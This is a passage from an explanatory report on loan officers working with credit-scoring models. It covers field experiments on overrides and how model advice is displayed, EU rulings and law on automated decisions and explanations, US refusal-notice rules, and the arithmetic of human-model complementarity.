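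Advice alone had no discernible effect on officers' bias between local and non-local borrowers. When the algorithm's decision stood unless an officer changed it, the gap in how much the two groups could borrow against a car shrank substantially, and the gap in their default rates did not widen. Officers still adjusted the algorithm's decisions, but only modestly. The Zhejiang officers, who had to file their own decision on every application, departed much further from the model.

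A company could also limit which parts of the decision an officer may change. Officers in Zhejiang could approve an applicant the model had refused and also set the interest rate. The power to approve lets officers use what they learn in the interview, but the power to set the rate makes it easy to do a favour for someone from home. A lender could let officers approve the applicant and record the new fact that justified it, but leave the interest rate to the model. This suggestion is an inference from these studies, none of which tested it.

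## What loan officers are shown: reasons, scores and simple signals

A loan officer who can override a model has to judge when it is wrong, and the lender chooses what information the officer sees. The lender might show only a recommendation, or add a probability, the model's reasons or dozens of facts about the applicant. In two field experiments, loan evaluators did best when they saw both many facts and the model's reasons. In another experiment, American loan specialists did better with a plain yes or no than with an exact probability.

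### Limited or rich information, with or without reasons

Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025), in *The Power of Disagreement*, ran a field experiment in which evaluators and an algorithm judged loan applications together. The evaluators had either limited or rich information about the applicants, and either saw the algorithm's reasons or did not. In all four conditions they first decided alone, then received the algorithm's recommendation and made a final decision.

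This design produces three decisions on the same application, the evaluator's, the algorithm's and a joint one, which the fraud experiments did not compare. The joint decisions were better than the evaluators' or the algorithm's alone, both at approving good applicants and at refusing bad ones, so they meet the first section's definition of complementarity.

Showing evaluators the reasons reduced the benefit of working together when they had limited information and increased it when they had rich information, according to *To Rehumanize A Dehumanized Process*, Lu's page of research summaries. A likely explanation is that evaluators with few facts cannot check a reason, so they can only accept or distrust it.

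Lu told ASU News that the algorithm was already highly accurate and that following it was usually sensible. The gain came from a few cases in which evaluators corrected its mistakes. Those who saw the reasons were better at choosing when to disagree with the algorithm, though they did not disagree much more often. The main improvement was that they refused fewer good applicants without approving significantly more bad loans.

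### Why a few overrides beat many

Lu also said that too much disagreement made decisions worse, and simple arithmetic shows why. If an evaluator overrides k of an algorithm's decisions and is right in a share q of those overrides, the evaluator corrects k × q mistakes and makes k × (1 − q) new ones, for a net gain of k × (2q − 1) correct decisions. If both kinds of error are equally harmful, overriding helps only when more than half of the overrides are right.

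| Overrides | Share that are right | Mistakes corrected | New mistakes | Correct decisions, of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 75% | 30 | 10 | 920 |
| 100 | 50% | 50 | 50 | 900 |
| 300 | 25% | 75 | 225 | 750 |

The evaluator in the bottom row finds three-quarters of the algorithm's mistakes, many more than the other two, but still gets by far the worst result. An evaluator who picked overrides at random would be right only 10% of the time, so the 50% standard is demanding when the algorithm is good.

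Wang and colleagues also found that differences between how evaluators and the algorithm made decisions led to more disagreement but no extra benefit. This weakens a common argument for teaming, that people and models complement each other because they make decisions differently. To benefit from those differences, the evaluator also needs a way to tell which of the two is wrong in a given case.

### When the model's reasons contradict each other

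One useful clue was self-contradiction, Wang and colleagues' term for cases where the factors the algorithm highlights seem inconsistent with each other. These contradictions prompted evaluators to disagree with the algorithm, and helped them do so when it was wrong.

In a hypothetical case, a lender has an applicant's phone location records as well as the usual application form. Its algorithm recommends refusing anyone whose chance of default is above 10%. It estimates this applicant's chance at 13% and lists its main reasons.

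| Reason | Effect on the chance of default |
|---|---|
| Starting point: the average applicant | 9% |
| Visited a hospital on 22 of the past 30 days | +7 points |
| Makes the same journey at the same time every weekday | −4 points |
| Has a loan from another lender | +1 point |

In past data, frequent hospital visits were linked to illness and lost income, while a regular journey was linked to a steady job. An evaluator who reads both reasons may realise that they describe the same trips. Someone who arrives at a hospital at eight every weekday morning probably works there. If the form lists the applicant as a nurse, the visits don't indicate illness. Without those 7 points, the estimate falls to 6%, and the evaluator should approve the loan.

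The evaluator needs both the reasons and the facts to find this mistake. Without the reasons, they would have to pick out two entries among dozens. They also need the occupation and travel records to explain what would otherwise be a worrying number of hospital visits.

Reasons can point in opposite directions without contradicting each other. A high income lowers an applicant's risk and a missed payment last year raises it, but both can be true and the algorithm can interpret both correctly. An evaluator who treated every mixed case as a contradiction would soon be in the bottom row of the override table. If the same contradiction recurs, the lender should also correct the model, since an algorithm trained on data from enough hospital staff could learn the exception.

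### Defaults at an Asian microlender

Lu and Zhang (2025), in *1 + 1 > 2?*, tested a similar combination of facts and reasons in a two-stage field experiment at a large Asian company that makes microloans to individuals. In the low-information version, evaluators saw 12 common facts, such as income, home ownership and repayment history with other microlenders. The other version added 60 more, including online shopping, phone use, alcohol and tobacco purchases, and visits to malls, cinemas and hospitals.

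W. P. Carey School of Business' *Better together*, an article about the study, gives these default rates:

| Who decided | Default rate |
|---|---|
| People, before the company introduced AI | 12.8% |
| People with the larger set of facts | 10.6% |
| AI alone with the larger set | 5.2% |
| People and AI together, with the larger set and explanations | 3.1% |

When evaluators had only the 12 facts, those with the AI's explained advice achieved a default rate 2.5 points lower than those without it. Most of that reduction could come from the advice itself rather than the explanations. Evaluators who had either the explanations or the extensive information, but not both, did not improve on the machine's own default rate. Those who had both achieved a lower rate than the machine.

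Lu explains this with the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, instinctive thinking and slow, analytical thinking. In Lu's view, a large amount of information makes the task hard enough to prompt slow thinking, and the AI's explanation gives evaluators an example of how to reason. Lu and Zhang report that evaluators began to connect newly noticed facts with others they had overlooked, which sometimes let them correct the machine. For example, the AI relied heavily on spending on online games, which is more common among men. Evaluators who rethought its decisions narrowed the resulting gap between men and women.

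Evaluators may well have thought harder, but part of the result could simply be due to the sixty extra facts, which gave them more information however they thought. The fall from 12.8% to 10.6% is especially weak evidence for slow thinking, because the first figure comes from before the company introduced AI, when the applicants or the economy may have been different.

### A lower default rate can hide refused applicants

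A lender can reduce its default rate by approving fewer people. Suppose the AI alone approves 500 applicants and 26 default, a rate of 5.2%. Evaluators then refuse 50 of the 500, including 12 of the future defaulters. The default rate falls to 14/450, or 3.1%, the same as the joint result in the experiment. But the evaluators have also refused 38 people who would have repaid.

If each default costs half the loan and each repaid loan earns 10% of its value, those refusals avoid losses equal to 6 loans and give up profit equal to 3.8, so the lender gains. If a default costs 30% and a repaid loan earns 15%, the refusals avoid losses equal to 3.6 loans and give up profit equal to 5.7, so the lender loses. The published default rates therefore show that the joint decisions were safer, but not whether they were more profitable. Wang and colleagues used the stronger measure, because they counted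 correct approvals as well as correct refusals.

An earlier experiment shows how much it can cost a lender to get repayment records for people it would usually turn away. Lu, Zhang and Li (2019), in *The Value of Alternative Data in Credit Risk Prediction*, worked with a Chinese microloan company that normally approved 40% to 45% of applicants. For three weeks in December 2017, the company picked 40% of its applicants at random and lent to all of them. Of these 5,214 borrowers, 59% defaulted, 25% paid in full but late, and 15% always paid on time. The company lost an average of 729 yuan per loan, or about 3.8 million yuan in total.

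Lu and Zhang took part in all three experiments, and game spending was a strong predictor both in 2017 and in the later microloan study. The lenders may therefore be the same, but the teams do not name them. Neither 2025 abstract mentions shared data or gives the number of loans and evaluators. The two later results should count as related evidence from one research group, not as independent confirmations.

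### A yes or no in place of a probability

In *Calibrated Coarsening*, Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) tried giving people less information by coarsening a signal, which means dividing its range into a few broad groups and revealing only the group. They recruited 149 American loan officers, underwriters and loan processors with an average of 12 years in the field. Each participant judged 50 real past applications in an online survey, ten under each of five conditions in random order, and earned ten cents for every correct decision.

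The specialists always saw eight facts: the loan amount, the regular payment, the applicant's age, income and months in the current job, and three credit scores. In four conditions they also received information from an AI model trained on 300,000 loans. One of these showed the model's estimate of the applicant's chance of repaying on time. The other three showed only whether that estimate was above or below a cut-off, which was 30%, 50% or 70% depending on the condition.

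| What specialists saw besides the application | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.8% |
| The AI's probability | 69.8% |
| Above or below 30% | 68.8% |
| Above or below 50% | 73.8% |
| Above or below 70% | 66.6% |

Specialists were 4 percentage points more accurate with the 50% signal than with the full probability, and 6 points more accurate than with no AI. They also decided about three seconds faster with the signal than with the probability. The signals with cut-offs at 30% and 70% also gave them less to read, but left accuracy about where it was without AI. This suggests that the 50% signal did not help merely by reducing reading.

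The 4-point gain has a 95% range of roughly 1 to 7 points, and falls to about 3 points when the analysis compares decisions on the same applications. Most of the gain came from refusing fewer good applicants, especially where specialists were unsure. The gain that Wang and colleagues found came from the same source.

However, the AI alone would have been right 82% of the time. Approving everyone would have been right 66% of the time, and the unaided specialists did barely better than that. The best signal closed about two-fifths of the gap between the unaided specialists and the AI. Dreyfuss and Hoong designed it for lenders that must leave the final decision to a person. A lender free to automate these decisions would have done better by using the AI alone.

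### How less information can improve a decision

The AI had all the information that the specialists saw, and more. Given the AI's score, a specialist's own estimate did not improve predictions of repayment. The specialists would therefore have done best to follow the AI, but they gave too much weight to their own estimates.

Suppose the AI estimates an applicant's chance of repaying at 55%, and a specialist who has read the application thinks it is 40%. The correct decision is to approve, but a specialist who averages the two figures gets 47.5% and refuses. Now suppose the screen shows only "above 50%", and applicants in this group have an average chance of 80%. The specialist averages 80% and 40%, gets 60%, and approves. The vaguer message leads to the better decision because it groups a marginal applicant with much stronger ones.

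The reverse happens just below the cut-off, where the average chance is, say, 20%. But the simple signal can also do harm, as the last row shows.

| AI's estimate | Specialist's own estimate | Correct decision | Average, with the AI's probability | Average, with yes or no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 40% | Approve | 47.5%: refuse | 60%: approve |
| 45% | 60% | Refuse | 52.5%: approve | 40%: refuse |
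| 95% | 15% | Approve | 55%: approve | 47.5%: refuse |

In the last row the AI is almost certain, but a specialist who strongly disagrees can't tell this from the signal. Whether the signal helps overall depends on how common each kind of case is. Such sharp disagreements should be fairly rare when the person and the model use the same facts. In the experiment, the 50% signal mainly swayed specialists whose own estimates were between about 40% and 90%, and the rest tended to follow their own judgment.

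Double counting may be one reason for the poor weighting. A specialist who is already pessimistic after seeing a low credit score may take a mediocre AI estimate as a second warning, although the estimate partly reflects the same score. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight and also treated them as independent of their own information. The simple signal can offset both errors without correcting the habits behind them, and no one has to work out which error a particular officer makes.

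### Where to put the cut-off

The best cut-off is usually close to the one the model would use if it decided alone. In the experiment, correct approvals and correct refusals earned the same reward, so a model acting alone would approve anyone with more than a 50% chance of repaying. Raising the cut-off to 70% would change the signal from yes to no for everyone in between. For applicants at 60%, a specialist who follows the signal would then be right 40% of the time instead of 60%. For applicants at 51%, accuracy would fall only from 51% to 49%. Small errors in the cut-off therefore reduce accuracy very little, but large errors reduce it a lot.

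Moving the cut-off also changes how persuasive the messages are. "Above 70%" is a stronger endorsement than "above 50%", and specialists approved more applicants after seeing it. But "below 70%" is a weaker warning than "below 50%", so they also refused fewer of the applicants who fell below the cut-off. In principle, a lender could gain by moving the cut-off away from the model's own if this persuaded enough people to follow good advice.

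Dreyfuss and Hoong prove that this gain is small under two main conditions. First, moving the cut-off slightly must leave nearly everyone's willingness to follow the signal unchanged. Second, at the model's own cut-off, approval must be worth about as much in cases where people follow the signal as across all cases. If neither condition fails by more than a small amount ε, the best cut-off is within C × ε of the model's own, where C is a fixed number. The second condition always holds when people have no information that the model lacks.

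A real lender would rarely set the cutoff at 50%, since a default usually costs far more than a repaid loan earns. The bank in the first section had a limit of a 10% chance of default, so its signal should show whether the chance of repayment is above or below 90%.

Loan officers may not be the best people to set the cut-off. When Dreyfuss and Hoong asked the specialists for their preferred cut-off, many chose one above 50%, which fits the trade's habit of looking for clearly good applicants. The specialists also did not reliably pick the format that suited them. Offered a choice, 69 wanted the probability, 45 wanted a yes or no, and 35 wanted no AI. About half of those who had done best with a yes or no asked for the probability.

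The benefit also varied from person to person. Men and women were about equally accurate without AI, but the 50% signal raised men's accuracy by 9.5 points and women's by 2.6. Specialists who believed they had little private insight gained 7.4 points, against 4.2 for the others. Dreyfuss and Hoong estimate that matching the cut-off to each specialist would add another 2.5 points, by moving almost half of them to 30% or 70%. This estimate needs a separate test because it comes from a statistical model with only ten decisions per person in each condition.

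### Deciding before seeing the recommendation

A lender can also change when the recommendation appears. Wang and colleagues had evaluators commit to a decision before seeing it, which may have made them read the application more carefully than officers who see the recommendation straight away. If so, some of the benefit came from deciding first, and a lender that copied only the display might miss that part.

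The prospect of a score may make people work harder. Innovations for Poverty Action, a research organisation, describes an experiment with a lender's credit committee. When members knew a score would follow their first evaluation, they became 3.9 percentage points more likely to reach a decision on an application. But providing scores did not change the default rate or the average loan size. Dreyfuss and Hoong varied the order too, and found that showing the AI's signal before the application made no systematic difference to decisions.

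The employee might not need to see the recommendation. *To Rehumanize A Dehumanized Process* summarises an experiment on purchasing at a Chinese environmental technology company. When buyers saw the AI's recommendations, they put in less effort and costs rose, but they worked harder when only their managers saw them. A lender could try showing recommendations only to loan officers' supervisors, though buyers who can bargain over prices may have more to gain from effort than officers who assess risk.

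### Reasons or a simple signal?

The experiments seem to give opposite advice because the people in them had different things to contribute. Dreyfuss and Hoong's specialists had eight facts that the AI had already used, and their judgement added nothing to its score. Disagreeing with the AI was therefore harmful on average, and the most useful display was the one that got people to follow it more often. In the field experiments, evaluators were sometimes right to disagree, and they needed enough detail to recognise when.

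At the microlender, the AI working alone also used the larger set of facts, so those evaluators did not necessarily have data that it lacked. They could add an understanding of what the facts meant, such as why a nurse goes to a hospital every day. This may also be why explanations worked there and failed in fraud review, where the explanations mostly pointed to things the analyst would have looked at anyway.

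A loan officer who has their own information about applicants can make worse decisions with a simple signal than with a probability. Suppose two applicants fall below a 50% cut-off, one at 48% and the other at 5%. In interviews, the officer learns that each has a relative who will help with the payments, which doubles the odds of repayment. The first applicant's chance rises to about 65% and the second's to about 10%. The officer should approve the first and refuse the second, but needs the probabilities to tell them apart because the signal is the same for both.

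Dreyfuss and Hoong's result may also depend on the task. They cite a concurrent study by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky in which people recruited online did no better at AI-assisted fact-checking with a coarsened signal than with full information. Dreyfuss and Hoong are now testing cases where people have private information, such as from an interview. None of these studies compared reasons with a simple signal on the same applicants, so the best explanation for their differing results is still an inference.

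A lender could also combine the two approaches. Dreyfuss and Hoong point out that the American mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac already give lenders broad categories such as "approve", "refer" and "ineligible". A lender could use a plain yes or no for most cases, and show the probability, the reasons and the full file for those it refers to an officer. Officers would have fewer chances to overrule good advice on routine applications, and more information where an override might be right. Better displays would not remove bad motives for overriding, such as the targets and personal ties that Chen and colleagues found in Zhejiang.

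Loan officers may also now learn very little from how an applicant writes, because applicants can use language models. Lu's page summarises an experiment in which 59 professional evaluators assessed 1,000 microloan applications, and the researchers varied the share written with a language model. When the share was 15% to 30%, evaluators approved more of the qualified borrowers and defaults did not rise. At 60% to 75%, the applications sounded alike, and evaluators made less effort and became more cautious. The resulting loans performed worse.

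A lender can check whether its officers know anything the model has missed by recording their estimates before they see the model's, much as Wang and colleagues did. If, among applicants with the same model score, those the officers rate higher repay more often, the officers do know something more, and details that help them use it are worth showing. If not, a simple signal is the safer choice, and the lender should ask whether it needs an officer for those decisions. To test the officers' low estimates too, the lender would have to lend to a small random sample of the applicants the officers refuse.

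## Credit refusals under the law: human review and reasons

A lender may want to do without loan officers if they add nothing to the model's score. In the European Union, it cannot base this choice only on accuracy and cost, because people have a legal right not to have software alone make certain important decisions about them. American credit law has no such right, but it requires lenders to give specific reasons for a refusal, whether a person or a model made the decision.

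### The SCHUFA case

SCHUFA is a private German company that sells scores estimating how likely people are to pay their debts. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the court papers as OQ after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held on her and to erase entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also argued that its customers made the actual decisions.

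OQ complained to the data protection authority of the state of Hesse in October 2018, lost, and appealed to a court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) how to interpret Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. There are three exceptions:

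- the decision is necessary for a contract with the person
- EU or national law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards
- the person has explicitly consented.

Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

In December 2023, the CJEU ruled in *OQ v Land Hessen* that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. Nobody disputed that software alone had produced the score, so the judges had to decide whether a score could be a "decision" and whether it affected OQ significantly enough. They read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score. They found the effect significant because, according to the Wiesbaden court, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low.

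The judges also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank could not, because it generally doesn't know how the agency calculates scores. The CJEU added that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so a company can break it even if no applicant objects. Boardman, in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*, points out that the duties now fall on the credit agency as well as the lender.

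The ruling does not define how heavily a lender must rely on a score for Article 22 to apply. A commentary in Verfassungsblog (2023) notes that it was not obvious that a SCHUFA score was a decision, and that the judges relied on the Wiesbaden court's description of how lenders used it. An agency whose customers give its score less weight could still argue that the article does not apply.

### When the clerk nearly always agrees

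Suppose a bank clerk decides 1,000 applications with an agency's score on the screen, and 300 of the scores are too low for approval. The clerk refuses 294 of those 300 applicants (98%), and also 70 of the 700 with adequate scores. The clerk departs from the score on 76 applications, or 7.6%, but only 6 of those involve a low score. On the CJEU's reasoning, the agency has probably made an automated decision about the low-scoring applicants, even though a clerk signs each refusal.

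SCHUFA does not settle cases where the bank calculates the score itself, because the gap that worried the judges arises when one company scores and another decides. The question in those cases is whether a decision is still "solely" automated when a person formally makes it. Cloisters' *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR* describes this as a long-standing concern. Under guidelines that European data protection authorities revised in 2018, a company cannot avoid Article 22 through token human involvement. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

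If the model is right about nearly all low-scoring applicants, a careful clerk will nearly always agree with it, so a high rate of agreement does not prove that the clerk is careless. A regulator would also need to know what the clerk reads, how long each review takes, and whether the clerk can depart from the score without a manager's permission.

Whether Article 22 applies depends on how much influence a person has over the decision, even if that influence doesn't improve it. The Zhejiang lender's officers often overrode the model, for example, but it is unclear whether they raised profit. A European bank that told its clerks to override more often just to avoid Article 22 could make its decisions worse. If its clerks know nothing relevant beyond what the model uses, the bank would do better to treat the decisions as automated, find an exception that applies, and offer a proper review to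 applicants who ask for one.

### Proposed changes to Article 22

Such a bank might rely on the contract exception, but it would have to explain why automation is "necessary" if a clerk could have made the decision. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, would let the bank use this exception even if a person could have made the decision. The campaign group EDRi (2026) objects that the proposal also turns Article 22 from a prohibition with limited exceptions into a permission with conditions.

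The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, seems to have dropped that restructuring early on, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). But the introductory text of a May draft, the Council's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), still said that automation is not ruled out just because a human could make the decision.

The Commission's proposal is not yet law. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that the Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 and that Parliament expects to agree its own in February 2027. As of December 2026, Article 22 therefore still has the wording that the CJEU interpreted. The proposal would make automated decisions easier to justify but would keep the applicant's right to ask for human review.

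### Explaining a score without giving away the formula

The right to human review is of little use to applicants who do not know why they were refused. In the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month after an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy enough. The agency said it had given certain facts about her "equal weighting", but the score it sent her suggested that her credit standing was very good.

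An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the agency had not explained itself properly. When CK tried to enforce that ruling, a court-appointed expert recommended disclosing her data, the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of other scores from the six months before and after, so that CK could check the calculation.

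The CJEU, by contrast, held that applicants have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data, in a form they can understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step meets that standard. The explanation must let applicants understand which of their data the company used, however complex the model is. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell applicants how far different data would have changed the result.

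A country cannot exclude trade secrets from the right of access as a general rule, as Austrian law did. If a company believes the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it has to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the applicant may see. This is a sensible compromise, because someone other than the company can check whether the secret is genuine and the explanation true. But the process is slow for the applicant. CK won her first ruling in October 2019, and in February 2025 the courts were still working out what the agency had to tell her.

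This right to an explanation applies to decisions that count as automated under Article 22. A bank whose clerks actually make the decisions may therefore owe applicants less explanation than a bank that uses software alone, even if a model strongly influences the clerks.

### American refusal notices

In the United States, the duty to explain a credit refusal applies whether a person or a machine made the decision. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender generally has 30 days after receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses, it must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. Saying only that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score or meet internal standards is not enough.

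Under the official commentary on Regulation B, the reasons a lender gives must be factors it actually considered, and it cannot leave out a principal reason because it looks odd. Listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. However, the lender does not have to say how or why a factor counted against someone, so it can give "length of residence" as a reason without saying whether the residence was too short.

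The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which writes Regulation B, issued circulars in 2022 and 2023 on credit refusals based on complex algorithms. The bureau said that a lender must give specific reasons even if its model is hard to interpret, and cannot tick the nearest box on a sample form when the real reason is something else. The circulars only interpret this duty, so withdrawing them would not remove it. In November 2025 the bureau proposed amendments to Regulation B on discrimination claims, the discouragement of applicants and special lending programmes, but the proposal did not target the duty to give reasons.

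### Turning a model's attributions into reasons

Lenders can draw these reasons from feature attributions. Suppose a lender refuses anyone whose estimated chance of default is above 10%, and its model estimates 16% for one applicant. For simplicity, each factor in this example adds percentage points to the total.

| Factor | This applicant | Average applicant | Average among those only just approved |
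|---|---|---|---|
| Card balances close to the limit | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Short time in current job | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Large loan relative to income | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Missed payments | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Chance of default | 16% | 8% | 10% |

The lender can turn these figures into a notice in four steps.

1. Subtract the average applicant's figures from this applicant's. Card balances account for 4 of the 8 extra points, loan size for 2, and the other factors for 1 each.
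2. Combine inputs that describe the same thing. If the model had five separate inputs about cards, each adding 0.8 points, none would reach the top of the list, although together they matter most.
3. Rank the results and keep the largest.
4. Describe them in terms that the applicant can check, such as "your card balances are 92% of your limits" instead of "revolving utilisation".

The notice would then give high card balances as the main reason, followed by the size of the loan. But if the lender compares the applicant with people it only just approved, time in the job accounts for 3 of the 6 extra points and becomes the main reason. The commentary on Regulation B allows either comparison. The applicant might therefore pay off card debt or stay longer in the job, depending on which one the lender used.

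Neither change would be enough. Reducing the card balances to the average applicant's level would lower the estimate to 12%, and staying in the job until time in the job added only 1 point would lower it to 13%. The applicant could get approval by reducing the card balances and also borrowing less, so that the loan's size added 1 point instead of 4. Together, these changes would lower the estimate to 9%. The applicant could learn this from the explanation the CJEU suggested, which covers how different data would have changed the result, but not from a list of principal reasons.

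That kind of explanation can also mislead. Several combinations of changes may lead to approval, and the lender might mention one that the applicant cannot make. The model may also have changed by the time the applicant reapplies.

An accurate reason can still be a bad reason to refuse someone. The hypothetical nurse in the previous section lost a loan because an algorithm treated daily trips to a hospital as a sign of illness. If the notice says "frequent hospital visits", the nurse can explain them. A vaguer phrase such as "travel pattern" would hide the mistake. (In the EU the lender would have a further problem, because Article 22 restricts automated decisions based on health data.)

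Attributions are also the wrong source for the notice when a person made the decision for another reason. If the model recommends approval and an officer refuses because the applicant's employer could not be reached, the notice must give the officer's reason. A system that fills in the notice from the model's attributions would give the applicant a false explanation.

### Human oversight under the AI Act

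The EU's AI Act classifies systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk, but exempts those that detect financial fraud. Article 14 requires suppliers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, and disregard or reverse that output. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the article names explicitly. Under Article 26, the lender must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

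These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them for credit scoring and the other uses on the same list to 2 December 2027 (Digital Watch, *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes*). The Council gave its final approval in June (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026), and the delay has been in force since July (Cornelißen, *Daten-Omnibus*, 2026).

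Article 86 of the Act may help applicants whom the GDPR's right to an explanation leaves out. It covers decisions that a lender bases on a high-risk system's output, even if a person makes the final decision. The lender must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

| | Which credit decisions it covers | What the applicant can get | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
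| GDPR | Solely automated decisions, including a score on which a lender draws strongly | An explanation, and normally human review | In force; amendments under negotiation |
| US credit law | Refusals by people or software | The specific principal reasons | In force |
| AI Act | Decisions based on a high-risk system's output | An explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision | High-risk duties start on 2 December 2027 |

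### Does a human reviewer protect the applicant?

The European rules are based on the assumption that a suitable person can catch a model's mistakes. The scholar Ben Green disputed this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which examined 41 policies. Green's first objection is that people cannot reliably catch these mistakes, because they defer to bad advice and override good advice. The experiments described earlier support this, since both pathologists and email analysts accepted some wrong advice from an AI.

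Green also objects that oversight rules can legitimise flawed systems. An agency can answer criticism of its algorithm by pointing to the person who checks it, and can blame that person when something goes wrong. The promise of human review then makes it easier for the agency to adopt a system it should not use.

Suppose a lender's model refuses 100 creditworthy applicants, and reviewers reverse 10 of those refusals. If the lender would otherwise have used the same model without reviewers, 10 more people get loans. But if a regulator would otherwise have made the lender fix a fault that caused half of the mistakes, the fix would have prevented 50 refusals, so 40 more people go without a loan under review. Green's objection is therefore strongest where oversight replaces improving or rejecting the model, and much weaker where the lender would have used the same model anyway.

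One reply is that Green was writing about governments. Someone who is refused a public benefit usually cannot apply elsewhere, while a borrower can try another lender, and lenders have a financial reason not to turn away good customers. Trying another lender helps less when many lenders use the same agency's score, because one wrong entry can lead all of them to refuse.

Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) argue in *Humans in the Loop* that a person in an automated process can do more than correct errors, for example by taking responsibility for the outcome or treating those affected with dignity. Lawmakers should therefore specify the person's role and equip that person for it. An applicant may well value a hearing even if the refusal stands, but a lender should not treat that as evidence that its reviews correct mistakes.

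In lending, at least, a review requested by an applicant differs from routine checking because the applicant can supply new facts. OQ believed that some of SCHUFA's entries were wrong, and a reviewer could check those entries without being better than the model at predicting default. The lending experiments also suggest that people help most when they know something missing from the data.

Such reviews cover only the applicants who ask for them. If 50 refusals are based on wrong records and one in ten of those applicants asks for a review, reviewers will see five of the 50 cases. A lender that finds a mistake this way should look for the same mistake in its other refusals.

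Green would replace individual overseers with institutional oversight. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify it and provide evidence that the planned human oversight works, and the public could then review and reject the plan. The AI Act requires some of this. Lenders that use high-risk credit scoring will have to assess its effect on people's rights before first using it and describe their oversight measures, but they will not have to show that their reviewers catch mistakes.

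### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer needs the authority to reverse a refusal and must not be penalised for using it. A bank that judges reviewers only by loan defaults encourages them to uphold refusals, just as the same measure would encourage loan officers to refuse applicants.

The time reviewers can spend on each refusal depends on how many the lender sends them. Two people each working seven and a half hours a day can spend three minutes on each of 300 refusals, which is barely enough to read the file. If they review only the 30 refusals that applicants contest, they have half an hour for each, long enough to call an employer or ask about a disputed debt.

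The reviewer also needs the application, the source of each important entry, the model's reasons and the applicant's reply. A reviewer who sees only the score and recommendation has no basis for finding an error. To limit automation bias, the reviewer could read the applicant's reply and form a view before seeing the score, as in Wang and colleagues' experiment.

A lender can test its reviewers with files for which it already knows the right answer. Suppose it gives them 20 refusals based on planted errors and 20 sound ones. Reviewers who uphold all 40 or reverse all 40 aren't telling faulty refusals from sound ones, and upholding them all gives applicants no protection. If the reviewers reverse 15 of the faulty refusals and only two of the sound ones, the lender has some evidence that the review works, at least for the kinds of error it planted.

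## When a person and a model together beat the better of the two

In the example at the end of the previous section, reviewers corrected 15 of the model's mistakes and made two new ones. A person improves on any model if they correct more of its mistakes than they introduce.

### Good and bad overrides

A person and a model achieve complementarity when

joint error < the smaller of the person's error and the model's error.

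For a yes-or-no decision, every override either corrects a mistake or makes a new one, so

joint accuracy = model's accuracy + good overrides − bad overrides,

with each term measured as a share of all cases. If the model is the more accurate of the two, the pair achieves complementarity exactly when good overrides outnumber bad ones. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, prove a version of this result and its mirror image. People who are more accurate than the model gain from it if, when they switch to its answer, they correct a mistake more often than they make one.

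In the first section's example, the model got 90 of 100 cases right, a person 80 and the two together 86. Suppose the person was right on 4 of the 10 cases the model got wrong.

| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person right | 76 | 4 |
| Person wrong | 14 | 6 |

The person and the model disagree on 18 cases, of which the model gets 14 right and the person gets 4 right. Someone who always picked the correct answer of the two would get 94 cases right, compared with the model's 90. A person who makes all 4 good overrides but also 8 bad ones gets 90 + 4 − 8 = 86. To beat the model, that person would have to recognise at least 11 of the 14 cases where their own answer is wrong.

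Campagner and colleagues report on 12 radiologists who classified knee injuries on MRI scans, first alone and then with a simulated AI. The AI was right in 1,242 of 1,548 readings. The radiologists corrected it 203 times and wrongly overruled it 249 times, which left 1,196 correct readings. The advice raised their accuracy from 76% to 77%, still below the AI's 80%.

The equation gives every error the same weight, but errors are rarely equally bad in security or lending. Suppose the 100 cases are alerts, each good override catches an intrusion the model had dismissed, and each bad one has someone investigate a harmless alert. At the costs assumed in the first section, the 4 good overrides save 2 million and the 8 bad ones waste 400, so the company is far better off even though accuracy falls from 90% to 86%. For the bank with the 10% limit, an officer's extra refusals save the bank money if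 more than one in ten of those applicants would have defaulted, and extra approvals make it money only if more than nine in ten repay.

### The average over 106 experiments

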